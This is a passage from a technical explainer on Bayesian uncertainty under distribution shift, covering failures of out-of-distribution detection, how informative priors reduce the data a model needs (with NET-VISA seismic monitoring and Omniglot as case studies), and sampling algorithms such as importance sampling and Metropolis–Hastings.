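| Single bump centred on x = 1 | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian process, RBF kernel | 1.09 | 2.00 |
| Gaussian process, periodic kernel | 1.09 | 1.09 |

All four priors give the ten observations the same marginal likelihood, so the data don't favor any of them. The reported uncertainty at x = 10 comes entirely from the prior.

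D'Angelo and Henning (2021) make this argument for neural networks in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*. A network's architecture and the prior on its weights together imply a prior over functions, which usually nobody chose deliberately. D'Angelo and Henning began with infinitely wide networks, which behave as Gaussian processes. Inference is then exact for regression, so a poor approximation to the posterior can't explain a bad result.

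On simple two-dimensional data, the RBF kernel gave low uncertainty near the training points and high uncertainty elsewhere. A standard network with ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, did not show this pattern clearly. In a network built from bump-shaped functions, uncertainty fell towards the edges of the plot, as in the table's second row. Networks of ordinary width, sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, behaved much like infinitely wide ones.

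In one thought experiment, only two functions are possible, g and h, and they differ at every input. A little data from anywhere is enough to show that g is right. All epistemic uncertainty then disappears, even at inputs unlike any in the training data. This reasoning is correct if g and h really are the only possibilities, so Bayesian inference does not by itself make unfamiliar inputs look uncertain.

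A good prior can make changes in the data harder to detect. On data with a known periodic pattern, D'Angelo and Henning found that switching from an RBF kernel to a periodic one cut the squared error on held-out points from 0.029 to 0.014. But the periodic kernel was also confident far outside the range of the data, so its uncertainty could not reveal that an input was new. That confidence is a fault only if the pattern does not continue there. The prior knowledge that lets a model learn from few examples also determines how it extrapolates, so the model will make confident errors wherever that knowledge is wrong outside the data.

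### When averaging over the posterior lowers accuracy

Bayesian neural networks can also lose accuracy when the data shift. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) reports results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. A Bayesian network sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo beat a conventionally trained one by more than five percentage points on ordinary test images, but on heavily pixelated images it was right 44% of the time, against 69% for the conventional network. In another experiment, networks trained on handwritten digits were tested on digits under simulated fog. One version of the Bayesian network did no better than guessing, while a deep ensemble, which averages several networks trained from different random starts, stayed above 90% accuracy.

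The cause is easiest to see in the corner pixels of the handwritten digit images, which are black (a value of zero) in every training image. The network multiplies a corner pixel's weight by zero, so the data provide no information about that weight, and its posterior is the same as its prior. Suppose the prior is a standard normal distribution and noise later raises the pixel's value to 3. Each sampled network then adds 3 times its own random weight to its calculation.

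In a linear model this does little harm. The random contributions average to zero, so the forecast stays the same, and its variance rises by 9, which is a useful warning. A neural network passes the sum through nonlinear units, so the errors no longer cancel, and later layers compound them. The noisy pixel alone would contribute max(0, 3w) after a ReLU unit, which averages about 1.2 over the prior. Conventional training normally includes a penalty on large weights, which pushes the useless weight to zero, so the pixel has no effect on the output.

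Izmailov and colleagues prove a more general version. If the training inputs never vary in some direction, for example because two neighbouring pixels are always equal, the posterior for the first-layer weights in that direction is the same as the prior. Noise disrupts such regularities, while rotating or shifting an image mostly preserves them. Consistent with this, the Bayesian networks did worst on noise and comparatively well on rotations.

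Their remedy is to give the first layer's weights a prior with covariance αS + εI, where S is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small constant. In a direction where the inputs never vary, the prior variance is only ε, so the weights stay near zero in that direction. The new prior raised accuracy on most kinds of corruption and made the Bayesian networks competitive with deep ensembles, although they still did worse than a single conventional network on images with altered contrast. The experiments used small networks because even these took hours on eight processors.

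The remedy also removes the disagreement between sampled networks that could have served as a warning. When the weights on a corner pixel are all close to zero, the networks agree however bright the pixel becomes. A designer has to decide whether the system should keep working as usual despite this kind of change or report it.

### Calibration on corrupted data

Most practical methods only approximate the posterior, and some avoid the problem just described because they stay close to conventionally trained networks. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of such methods under distribution shift. They distorted photographs from CIFAR-10 and the larger ImageNet collection in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. They also tested text classifiers on newsgroup topics absent from training. Finally, they tested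 models of advertising clicks, trained on a data set of 37 million examples, by replacing a growing share of the categories in the data with random ones.

The comparison included a plain network and the same network with temperature scaling, which adjusts its confidence by a single factor chosen on held-out data. It also included deep ensembles of ten networks, variational inference, and dropout, which switches off random units and averages the resulting forecasts. Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the shift grew. Good calibration on ordinary test data did not predict good calibration on shifted data. Temperature scaling worked well without shift but fell behind as the distortions got stronger, and on the advertising data it gave worse probabilities than the plain network.

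Deep ensembles did best on most measures, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. To check whether the advantage came from having more parameters, the researchers doubled the width of the single networks, which did not help under moderate or strong shift. Variational inference did best on handwritten digits but was hard to get working on larger problems, so results on small benchmarks were a poor guide to performance on larger ones. The study supports averaging over several networks, but it gives no reason to expect that predictions made with 80% confidence will still be right 80% of the time after a large change in the data.

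### Why a low input probability is a poor alarm

Nalisnick and colleagues tested whether generative models can detect images unlike their training data. They trained Glow, a neural network that computes an exact probability density for any image, on CIFAR-10, then tested it on photographs of house numbers from the SVHN collection. Glow gave the house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images held out of training. The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension and the CIFAR-10 images 3.464, where a lower figure means a higher density. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference is about 3,300 bits, and a typical house number got a density about 2^3300 times as high as a typical CIFAR-10 image.

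The same thing happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with two other types of generative model. Averaging five Glow models changed almost nothing. When the datasets were swapped, a model trained on house numbers did not give a higher density to CIFAR-10.

A single bell curve shows part of the explanation. If a model has mean zero and variance s², the average log density of data with mean zero and variance v is a constant minus v/(2s²). Data that vary less than the training data therefore get a higher average log density. House numbers have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them. Nalisnick and colleagues derived a similar approximate formula for a restricted version of Glow, and it predicts higher density for house numbers whatever values the trained parameters take. As the formula implies, making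 images greyer raised their density, and images of one uniform colour had the highest density.

The effect is extreme in high dimensions. For a draw of 3,072 independent values from a standard normal distribution, the density is highest where every value is zero. The density there is e^1536 times that of a typical draw, yet draws almost never land near that point. One can instead test whether an input's density is typical, neither too low nor too high. But Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that typicality has several definitions, that these can classify the same input differently, and that the choice between them can be arbitrary.

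Li and colleagues think the problem would remain whatever model was used. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x comes from a new source are the prior odds multiplied by p(x | new) / p(x | old), and a detector that looks only at p(x | old) ignores p(x | new). In their example, familiar data come from a normal distribution centred on 0 and new data from one centred on 2, both with variance 1. The values 1.5 and −1.5 have the same density under the familiar distribution, but if both sources are equally likely beforehand, the odds that 1.5 is new are 2.7 to 1 and the odds that −1.5 is new are 1 to 150. A better model of the familiar data would not help such a detector tell the two values apart. In one of their experiments on image features, detection steadily improved as they made the model of the familiar data worse.

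Change-point detection does not have this gap, because it computes both probabilities in the ratio. The doctor could compare a probability of 0.14 under the old run with 0.5 under a new one because the outcome was still either recovery or failure, and a flat prior over recovery rates reasonably described what might come next. Nobody has a comparable description of all the images a camera might record.

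### Detectors based on a classifier's uncertainty

Li and colleagues make a similar objection to detectors that use an ordinary classifier, which learns only what it needs to separate its own categories. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks until it was 95% accurate, then showed it dogs. The network's internal features for dogs and cats overlapped almost entirely. A detector based on distance between features had an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen familiar one.

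Detectors based on the classifier's confidence do not separate uncertainty about an image's label from uncertainty about whether the image comes from the same source as the training data. A familiar photograph may have no single right label because it contains both a desk and a keyboard, and an unfamiliar object can still fit clearly into one category. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, the confidence-based detectors also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

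Epistemic uncertainty leaves out doubt about ambiguous labels, but it can still miss a change in the data because it shrinks as data accumulate, even if all the data are of one kind. In the regression example, 10,000 observations at x = 1 instead of ten would reduce the forecast variance at x = 10 from 10.09 to 1.01, although every training input would still be x = 1. Li and colleagues found that, in a classifier with a Bayesian final layer, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as they added familiar training data, approaching that of a classifier with no parameter uncertainty.

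With enough data, uncertainty vanishes only for parameters that the data constrain, so their argument is too sweeping if it means that parameter uncertainty always vanishes. Izmailov and colleagues proved that the weight on a pixel that is always black keeps its prior variance, even after a billion images. Whether epistemic uncertainty survives in large data sets, and in which directions, therefore depends on the model. This supports the narrower conclusion that low epistemic uncertainty is no evidence that an input is familiar.

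The remedies that Li and colleagues examined help only partly. A network trained with an extra category for "anything else" mainly assigns to it things that resemble that category's training examples. One network learned to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "anything else" examples. It correctly put bottles and cans in that category, but not hamsters and mice. Training a network to make uncertain predictions on a broad set of unrelated images improved detection on most tests, but lowered accuracy on distorted versions of familiar images by more than ten percentage points. Larger networks trained on more data do better, but even the largest one tested, trained on images from across the internet, had features that could not fully separate familiar from unfamiliar categories.

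The most encouraging result for a language model comes from Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*. They trained one layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 further on science textbooks, producing one version with conventional training and another made up of ten copies trained in parallel with a sampling algorithm. The algorithm adds a controlled amount of noise to each step so that the copies approximate draws from the posterior. The test used 100 scientific statements with the last word missing, in English and in a Samoan translation, and the detector had to identify the Samoan ones using the model's uncertainty about the next word.

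| Model | Uncertainty used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 without further training | total | 0.62 |
| Conventional training | total | 0.80 |
| Ten sampled copies | total | 0.90 |
| Ten sampled copies | epistemic only | 0.95 |

Averaging the ten copies accounts for the rise from 0.80 to 0.90, and separating out epistemic uncertainty adds the remaining 0.05. This separation makes sense for language because many next words are often acceptable, so total uncertainty is high even on familiar text. The sampled version was slightly worse at its main task, with a loss of 4.4 on the English statements against 4.2 for conventional training.

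This is a small test of an easy shift. Simple software can tell Samoan from English, and the harder practical problem is recognizing an English question on a subject the model has not mastered. The test also compares ten networks with one, so it can't show whether the sampling noise mattered or whether an ordinary deep ensemble would have done as well. Duffield and colleagues note that with large data sets the noise is very small and the two methods are nearly the same. Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Position* that sampling is now practical for networks with millions of parameters, and they cite this experiment as their example of detecting unfamiliar inputs.

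How the samples were drawn made a large difference. When Duffield and colleagues took them from one long run instead of ten parallel ones, epistemic uncertainty detected the Samoan text no better than before. They suspect that the single run stayed close to one solution, so its samples made similar predictions.

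## How prior knowledge reduces the data needed

A model's prior largely determines its predictions where data are missing. It also affects how much data the model needs before it predicts well, and a simple inequality quantifies this effect.

### The cost of a prior in bits

The log loss of a forecast is its log score with the sign reversed, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A forecaster who gave probability 1/2 to what happened loses one bit, and one who gave it 1/4 loses two.

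Suppose a Bayesian forecaster considers several hypotheses. Hypothesis h has prior probability w_h and gives probability p_h(x_1…x_n) to a whole sequence of observations. If the forecaster uses the posterior predictive distribution at every step, the product of the forecasts is the marginal likelihood, which is a sum of non-negative terms and so at least as large as any one of them:

p(x_1…x_n) = Σ w_k p_k(x_1…x_n) ≥ w_h p_h(x_1…x_n)

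Taking logarithms and reversing the signs gives

total loss of the Bayesian forecaster ≤ total loss of h + log₂(1/w_h)

The mixture's total log loss therefore exceeds that of a hypothesis with prior probability 1/8 by at most 3 bits, and that of one with prior probability 1/1024 by at most 10. This bound holds for every possible sequence, whether or not the hypothesis is true. Because it limits the total, an excess of 10 bits over 1,000 forecasts averages 0.01 bits per forecast. If every hypothesis is poor, however, the bound guarantees only that the mixture will be little worse than the best of them.

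The number of observations needed depends on how much evidence each one provides. Suppose a drug helps 75% of patients, and a doctor considers only two hypotheses: that it helps 75%, and that it helps 50%. Each patient then provides, on average, 0.19 bits of evidence for the true rate. If the doctor initially assigns the true rate a probability of 1/8, it takes about 15 patients to make the two hypotheses equally probable. If she starts at 1/1024, it takes about 53.

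With the better prior, she needs 38 fewer patients, but she can't give every hypothesis a prior of 1/8. Priors must sum to 1, so at most eight hypotheses can have a prior that high. Raising the prior of some hypotheses lowers that of others, so a prior reduces the data needed only if it contains real information about the problem.

When the unknown is a continuous quantity, no single value has a positive prior probability, and the loss instead grows slowly with the data. A doctor with a flat prior on the recovery rate loses 1.1 bits after three recoveries in four patients, compared with someone who used the best-fitting rate from the start. After 300 recoveries in 400 patients, she has lost 4.2 bits. In well-behaved models, each unknown parameter adds a loss of roughly ½ log₂ n bits over n observations, or about 5 bits over 1,000. Knowledge that fixes a parameter in advance avoids that loss.

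### Learning the prior from related tasks

A hierarchical model estimates the prior from other tasks of the same kind. For a company that has tested many drugs, it has three levels:

a, b ~ a broad prior

θ_j ~ Beta(a, b) for each drug j

recoveries_j ~ Binomial(n_j, θ_j)

Here θ_j is the recovery rate of drug j and n_j is the number of patients who took it. The results for all the drugs together give a posterior for a and b, and their Beta curve becomes the prior for the next drug. Suppose the earlier drugs had an average recovery rate of 0.4. The table shows how the forecast for the next patient on a new drug depends on how much the earlier drugs differed.

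| Prior for the new drug | After 3 recoveries in 4 | After 300 recoveries in 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, Beta(1,1) | 0.67 | 0.749 |
| Earlier drugs much alike, Beta(8,12) | 0.46 | 0.733 |
| Earlier drugs very different, Beta(0.8,1.2) | 0.63 | 0.748 |

If the earlier drugs had similar results, four patients are weak evidence that this one is exceptional, and the forecast stays near 0.4. If their results varied widely, their average is a poor guide to the new drug, and the forecast depends mostly on the four patients. The model estimates this variation from the data and uses it to set how much weight the earlier drugs get. Three earlier drugs would be too few to estimate the variation well, and the new drug must be the same kind as the earlier ones.

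### Learning a character from one example

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum applied this idea to handwriting in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015), which presented Bayesian Program Learning. Their data set, Omniglot, has 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, with each character drawn by 20 people.

The model is a probabilistic program that writes characters. It chooses a number of strokes, builds each one from a library of short pen movements, and starts it either at a fresh position or somewhere on an earlier stroke. These choices define a character. A second stage draws one example of the character, with small variations in the pen's path, and turns it into an image. The prior for a new character is what the researchers learned from recordings of people drawing 30 of the alphabets: which movements are common, how many strokes characters usually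 have and how strokes tend to join.

In the main test, people and programs saw one image of an unfamiliar character and had to find it among 20 characters from the same alphabet drawn by someone else. The program searched for sequences of strokes that could have produced one image and computed how well they explained the other. It erred in 3.3% of trials, and people erred in 4.5%. A Siamese network, a type of neural network trained to judge whether two images match, erred in 8.0%, and a standard image-recognition network in 13.5%. When the researchers reduced the training set from 30 alphabets to five, the program's error rate rose only to about 4%, while the standard network's rose to about 23%.

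The comparison was somewhat unequal because the program learned from recorded pen movements, while the networks learned only from finished images. Part of the program's advantage may therefore have come from richer data.

Networks have since overtaken the program on this task. *The Omniglot challenge*, a 2019 progress report by the same three researchers, lists a network with an error rate of 1.5%, trained on more alphabets and on distorted copies of the images. Prototypical networks, a well-known design, still had an error rate of 13.7% when trained on only the original 30 alphabets. The program's built-in knowledge of pen strokes had substituted for the additional examples used to train the best network.

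### Learning the rules of an environment

A program can also describe how an environment responds to actions. In *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation*, Curtis, Tang and colleagues (2025) learned such programs from ten demonstrations per task. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state of the world and has to act on its beliefs about that state.

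Their simplest problem has two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure. The agent can open a door or listen, and when it listens, it hears the tiger behind the correct door 85% of the time. An agent that knows this figure and starts out considering both doors equally likely is 85% sure the tiger is on the left after hearing it there once, and 97% sure after hearing it there twice. But the agent has to learn this figure as part of its model, along with the effects of its actions, the rewards and the possible starting states.

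The learning procedure has three steps:

1. A language model, which here supplies the prior knowledge, reads some recorded examples and writes short programs for the four parts of the model.
2. The system checks what share of the recorded data each program allows, meaning that the program gives it a probability above zero. The language model then sees examples that a program failed to allow and repairs it.
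3. The agent plans with the resulting programs, and after each attempt it adds its own experience to the data.

Curtis and colleagues tested this on the tiger problem, another classic problem and five small grid worlds with obstacles such as lava and locked doors. They altered the grid worlds so that the language model could not recall them from its training. Over five learning runs of ten attempts each, the method matched or beat every alternative on every problem. One alternative, which counted outcomes separately for each state, failed to generalise because many tasks had far more possible starting states than the demonstrations covered. A short program needs less data because it has few unknowns and applies the same rule in every state.

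The demonstrations and the agent's own experience both mattered. An agent that learned only from the demonstrations walked into lava, because none of them had shown that lava kills. Without demonstrations, the agent rarely discovered by chance that a key opens a door.

Besides the ten demonstrations, people supplied code that defined the possible states, actions and observations, and after each attempt the agent learned the true states that had been hidden from it. The method can learn from little data which events are possible, but its check on the programs is a weak test of how probable those events are. For example, a program in which listening is right 99% of the time allows the same observations as one with the true figure of 85%, but an agent using the first program would be far too confident after a single sound.

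### NET-VISA: physics in place of data

NET-VISA, the seismic monitor from the first section, is a large practical system that benefits from prior knowledge. Its developers built it for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), whose data centre in Vienna processes the stations' recordings.

Software at the data centre reports an "arrival" whenever recent ground movement at a station rises far enough above its longer-term average. It records the time, the strength, the direction the wave came from and its slowness, which depends on how steeply the wave came up through the Earth. In one week of test data, the software detected roughly 120,000 arrivals at about 120 seismic stations, and the CTBTO's analysts recognised 832 events. NET-VISA must infer which arrivals belong together, and where and when each event happened.

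Arora, Russell and Sudderth, in *NET-VISA*, describe a model that generates arrivals in the following way:

- Events occur at random, 4.6 times an hour on average, at any depth down to 700 kilometres. Each additional unit of magnitude makes them ten times rarer.
- An event's location comes from a smoothed map of past events with probability 99.9%, and from anywhere on Earth with probability 0.1%.
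- Each event sends out 14 types of wave. The probability that a station detects one depends on the event's magnitude and depth and on its distance from the station.
- A wave's arrival time is the time of the event plus the travel time from a standard seismological model plus a random error.
- The software also reports false arrivals. Some come from noise, and others from the vibrations that follow a strong wave, which account for up to half of all arrivals.

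Because NET-VISA uses the travel-time model, it doesn't have to learn how fast waves cross the Earth, only the errors in the model's predictions. For this, 2.5 months of data with 8,313 events were enough. Some stations had recorded few waves of a given type, so Arora and colleagues used a hierarchical prior. The less data a station has, the closer its estimates are to the average of all stations.

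### How NET-VISA explains the arrivals

NET-VISA scores each proposed event by comparing how probable the whole list of arrivals is if the event happened with how probable it is if the event did not happen and the arrivals assigned to it were false.

Suppose a station would detect a proposed event 90% of the time. If the station has no matching arrival, the event's score is divided by ten. If it has an arrival whose measurements are 100 times as probable for this event as for a false arrival, the score is multiplied by 0.9 × 100 = 90. Conventional methods usually ignore stations that detected nothing.

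NET-VISA starts its search by treating every arrival as false. An arrival's slowness and direction imply a distance and a bearing, which together suggest a location. The search tries points around that location and keeps the best candidate event. It then alternates between reassigning arrivals to events and trying 100 small random changes to each event's position, depth, time and magnitude. Finally, it deletes any event that is less probable than its absence.

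The result is the single most probable explanation the search can find, whereas a full Bayesian analysis would give a distribution over explanations. Arora and colleagues call this "not fully Bayesian in spirit" and chose it so that they could compare the output directly with the older system's. This loses information when two explanations are almost equally good. For one weak event north of New Zealand, which only three stations had detected, the posterior had peaks at different locations. NET-VISA reported one, and the analysts' location was two degrees away, near another. Reporting a single answer hides the second peak from the user, and the calibration guarantee for exact posteriors does not apply to that answer.

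### How many more events it finds

On the test week, NET-VISA found 88.5% of the analysts' events and the older system found 69.7%, with the same share of false events. NET-VISA therefore missed about 60% fewer events. The gain depended heavily on where the stations were. In the table, the gap is the widest angle around an event with no station that detected it, so a large gap means the detecting stations were all on one side.

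| Widest gap between stations | Events | Older system found | NET-VISA found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 90° | 55 | 100% | 100% |
| 90° to 180° | 260 | 93.5% | 96.5% |
| 180° to 270° | 273 | 59.7% | 88.3% |
| Over 270° | 244 | 48.8% | 77.0% |

The better model helped most when the data left an event's location uncertain, which is where one would expect prior knowledge to matter. It made no difference when stations surrounded the event, because the data were then sufficient to locate it.

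The data centre ran its own test over three months in 2012. The older system missed 1,977 of 7,898 events and NET-VISA missed 1,084, a reduction of 45%. For 340 of these events, the detection software had not picked up enough arrivals for either system to find the event. If these are excluded, the reduction is 55%. About half of the events that each system reported matched nothing in the analysts' bulletin.

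Some of those unmatched events were probably real. Arora and colleagues compared the detections from the test week with a catalogue from the denser network of stations in the United States, which listed 132 events there. NET-VISA found 14% of them and the CTBTO's analysts found 3%. The analysts also start from the older system's output, so using their bulletin as the standard may understate NET-VISA's advantage.

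### Events that the older system finds

A nuclear test could take place where earthquakes are rare, and the map of past events would then count against it. The 0.1% chance assigned to a location anywhere on Earth limits this penalty. By the same reasoning as the log-loss bound, an event in an unexpected place loses at most log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits, compared with a prior that treats all places alike. For a large explosion, the evidence from many stations easily outweighs that loss. NET-VISA gave North Korea's 2013 test a score of 821.5 in natural-log units, and the location contributed only −12.7. But the weak event north of New Zealand scored just 16 in total, and an unfavourable location could eliminate a real event with a score that low.

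Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation and comparison of the results of the NET-VISA seismic event association*, compared NET-VISA with three reference bulletins, including one from China's national earthquake centre. They found it generally better than the older system, but it missed some events that the older system had detected. They suggest that these events may lie in quiet regions with too little history for NET-VISA to score them sensibly.

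Removing the map is not a good solution, because the knowledge that occasionally rules out a real event also rules out false ones. When Arora, Arora and colleagues (2023) gave every location the same prior probability in *The Effects of Uniform Prior and Event Definition Criteria*, NET-VISA found more of the events in the analysts' bulletins but also reported very many spurious ones.

A prior can also contain too little knowledge. NET-VISA's original model treated all depths down to 700 kilometres as equally probable, although seismologists know where deep earthquakes tend to occur. The test week included 31 events deeper than 400 kilometres, of which NET-VISA found 17 and the older system found 20. These numbers are too small to prove that NET-VISA is weaker on deep events, but the depth prior is an obvious thing to improve.

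### Its use by the test-ban organisation

The CTBTO introduced NET-VISA gradually. Since January 2018, its analysts have reviewed the older system's events first and then additional ones from NET-VISA. By 2025 they were considering NET-VISA as the starting point, but some experts worried that its automatic weekly retraining might one day go wrong and disrupt operations.

In *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*, Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues responded by estimating the priors once from about ten years of data, where the weekly version had used about three months. With about forty times as much data, the share of the analysts' events that NET-VISA found rose from 77% to 78%. Older data may fit the current network of stations less well, which would hide part of the benefit of using more data, but the small gain also suggests that a model with this much built-in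 physics learns most of what it can from a few months of data.

In 2025 the CTBTO's technical working group approved this version as the new starting point for the analysts' review, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which gives no date for the switch. NET-VISA forms some events that do not meet the organisation's official criteria, which require detections at enough stations. Nikolova and Spiliopoulos (2023), in *NET-VISA in Operational and Test Environments*, found that applying the criteria to NET-VISA's output reduced its performance by 5%. They argue for revising the criteria, which date from an earlier period and were partly meant to limit the analysts' workload.

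*Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (Moore and Russell, 2017) presented SIGVISA, a research successor to NET-VISA that puts more physics into the model. SIGVISA models the recorded vibrations, whereas NET-VISA starts from the arrivals that detection software has picked out. Neighbouring events produce similar vibrations because their waves pass through the same rock, so SIGVISA can recognise a weak event from a single station if its data include another event nearby. It samples from the posterior by MCMC.

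In two weeks of data from the western United States, SIGVISA found 19.3% of the events in a detailed regional catalogue. The CTBTO's older system found 6.4% with the same share of false events, and NET-VISA found 7.3% with slightly fewer false ones. At that setting, SIGVISA and the older system each found six of the 24 events that were more than 50 kilometres from any earlier one. SIGVISA's computation ran for 48 hours on 840 processor cores. NET-VISA had processed a week of global data in four and a half days on a single core.

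### When the prior is wrong, and when it stops mattering

A prior based on past cases can make forecasts less accurate than a flat prior would when the new case is unlike the old ones. Suppose the drug company's earlier drugs led to the prior Beta(8,12), but the new drug helps 90% of patients. After nine recoveries in ten patients, the company's forecast for the next patient is a 0.57 chance of recovery, while a flat prior would give 0.83. After 90 recoveries in 100, the forecasts are 0.82 and 0.89. They nearly agree only after about 1,000 patients, at 0.89 and 0.90.

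A prior of zero is worse, because multiplying it by any likelihood still gives zero. If NET-VISA's map had given zero probability to places without past earthquakes, the system could never have reported an explosion there, however clear the recordings. Reserving a probability of 0.1% for unexpected events avoids this. It multiplies the probability of everything else by 0.999, which adds only 0.0014 bits of log loss per event.

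A good prior also matters little when data is ample. The doctor who started at 1/8 is at most 7 bits ahead of the one who started at 1/1024, a negligible difference over a million forecasts. Richard Sutton made a broader version of this argument in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built in human knowledge and made early progress, but general methods that could use more computation eventually overtook these approaches. The Omniglot results fit that pattern.

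The argument is weaker where data can't grow with computing power. Nuclear tests and large earthquakes are rare, and a new drug has few patients at first. NET-VISA's advantage was greatest for events that few stations were well placed to record, and such events will keep occurring no matter how many years of recordings accumulate.

### Pretraining as a source of prior knowledge

The most serious challenge to hand-written priors is that large neural networks now acquire prior knowledge without anyone writing it down. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) showed that OpenAI's GPT-3, a network trained to predict the next word of text, could often perform a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. Training on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) had already made sensible continuations probable, so a few examples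 were enough to indicate which task the user wanted.

In terms of the log-loss bound, pretraining acts like a prior that gives useful hypotheses a high probability before the new data arrive. It also resembles a hierarchical model, since experience with many tasks reduces the data needed for the next one. The total amount of data has not fallen, but developers collect it once, from plentiful sources, and every later task benefits. Pretraining helps less with subjects that the training text hardly covers.

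An explicit prior is easier to inspect and correct than the assumptions in a pretrained network. A seismologist who thinks that 0.1% is too low a probability for events in unexpected places can change that number and measure the effect. A pretrained network has no single number to change, and its users have to discover its assumptions by testing its answers. They also can't confidently apply the calibration theorem, because they don't know which prior, if any, the network's forecasts correspond to. Researchers can partly avoid these problems by training a network on data simulated from a prior they have chosen.

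The two sources of knowledge can also work together, as in the experiments with grid worlds. Curtis and colleagues compared their method with a language model that chose each action directly, given the same information. The language model sometimes did well, but it often repeated the same moves endlessly, and it failed to infer that obstacles block the way even though the demonstrations contained collisions. Later language models may avoid such mistakes. But when the language model wrote its knowledge as a program instead, the system could test the program against the recorded data and send back the cases the program got wrong.

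## How inference is computed and why its cost grows

A detailed prior reduces the data a model needs, but a more detailed model usually makes the posterior harder to compute, as it did for SIGVISA. Most probabilistic programming systems use variants of four algorithms: importance sampling, Metropolis–Hastings, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and variational inference.

### The normalising integral

For any single θ, one run of the program gives the prior times the likelihood. The marginal likelihood p(D) is much harder to compute because it adds up that product over every possible θ. With ten values for each unknown, two unknowns require 100 evaluations and twenty require 10^20, which would take about 3,000 years at a billion evaluations per second. Nearly all of those evaluations are wasted, because the product is practically zero for almost every θ.

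Rejection sampling avoids the grid but has the same problem. In Staton's example of a 51–49 poll, one run in 101 is accepted if it has to match only the totals. If it has to match all 100 answers in order, only about one in 10^31 is accepted, although the order adds no information about the vote share.

The four algorithms all avoid computing p(D) exactly. They still have to find the small region where most of the posterior probability lies.

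### Importance sampling and sequential Monte Carlo

Importance sampling starts with a model, the data and a proposal, which is a distribution q(θ) that is easy to draw from. It repeats two steps:

1. Draw θ from q.
2. Give the draw the weight w = p(D | θ) p(θ) / q(θ).

The output is a list of weighted draws. The weighted average of any quantity estimates its posterior mean, and the plain average of the weights estimates p(D). The weighting method in the first section is the special case where q is the prior, so each weight is the likelihood.

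The method fails when a few draws carry almost all the weight. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that under fairly general conditions the number of draws needed is about

exp( KL(posterior ‖ proposal) )

with the divergence in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give. With far fewer draws the estimates are unreliable, and with far more they are accurate. A divergence of 20 nats requires about 485 million draws, and each further nat multiplies the number by 2.7.

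In the first section's example of a line through five points, the posterior for the slope has a divergence of 3.8 nats from the prior, so about 46 draws are enough. A model with five unrelated slopes, each with its own five points, has a divergence of 19 nats and needs about 200 million draws. Better data also increases the number of draws needed. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows that the posterior moves further from the prior when the observation noise shrinks, the prior widens or the number of unknowns grows. If the posterior for a slope becomes ten times narrower, the method needs ten times as many draws.

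The variance of the weights, which analysts have often used to judge the method, can be misleading. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) describes a case where the estimate's theoretical variance is infinite but the divergence, and so the required number of draws, is finite. A variance calculated from the draws can instead make the estimate look more reliable than it is, because the weights may all look alike if no draw has landed in the important region.

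Sequential Monte Carlo divides the problem into stages. It suits data that arrive in order, such as a robot's distance readings as it moves through a building. The algorithm keeps a set of N guesses, called particles, and does the following for each new reading:

1. Extend every particle with a proposed value for the newest unknown, such as the robot's current position.
2. Weight each particle by how well it predicts the reading, with a correction for the proposal.
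3. Draw N new particles from the old ones in proportion to their weights, which copies the good ones and drops most of the bad ones.

The output is a set of particles that approximates the posterior after each reading. A single jump of 20 nats requires 485 million draws, but covering the same distance in ten stages of 2 nats requires only about seven draws per stage. In practice, errors build up from stage to stage, so users run hundreds or thousands of particles.

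The third step also causes the algorithm's typical failure. If early readings are misleading, the algorithm may drop particles that later readings would have supported, and it can't bring them back. After many stages, all the surviving particles may descend from a single ancestor, which leaves only one value for the robot's starting position, however uncertain that position is.

### Metropolis–Hastings

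Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) moves one value of θ around the posterior. Metropolis–Hastings, the basis of most MCMC methods, needs a starting value and a rule for proposing moves. In its simplest form, it repeats these steps:

1. Propose a new value θ′ by adding random noise to the current θ.
2. Compute the ratio of p(D | θ′) p(θ′) to p(D | θ) p(θ). Dividing both by p(D) would not change the ratio, so the algorithm never needs p(D).
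3. If the ratio is at least 1, move to θ′. Otherwise move with probability equal to the ratio, or stay and count θ again.

When the rule proposes some moves more often than their reverse, the ratio includes a correction factor.

When the chain in the slope example is at 2, it accepts a proposed move to 2.1 with probability 0.60 and a proposed move to 1 with probability 1 in 80 billion. From 1, it always accepts a proposed move to 2.

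The rule works because it balances the traffic between every pair of values. Write π for the posterior. A chain that is at θ with probability π(θ) moves to θ′ at a rate proportional to

π(θ) × min(1, π(θ′)/π(θ)) = min(π(θ), π(θ′))

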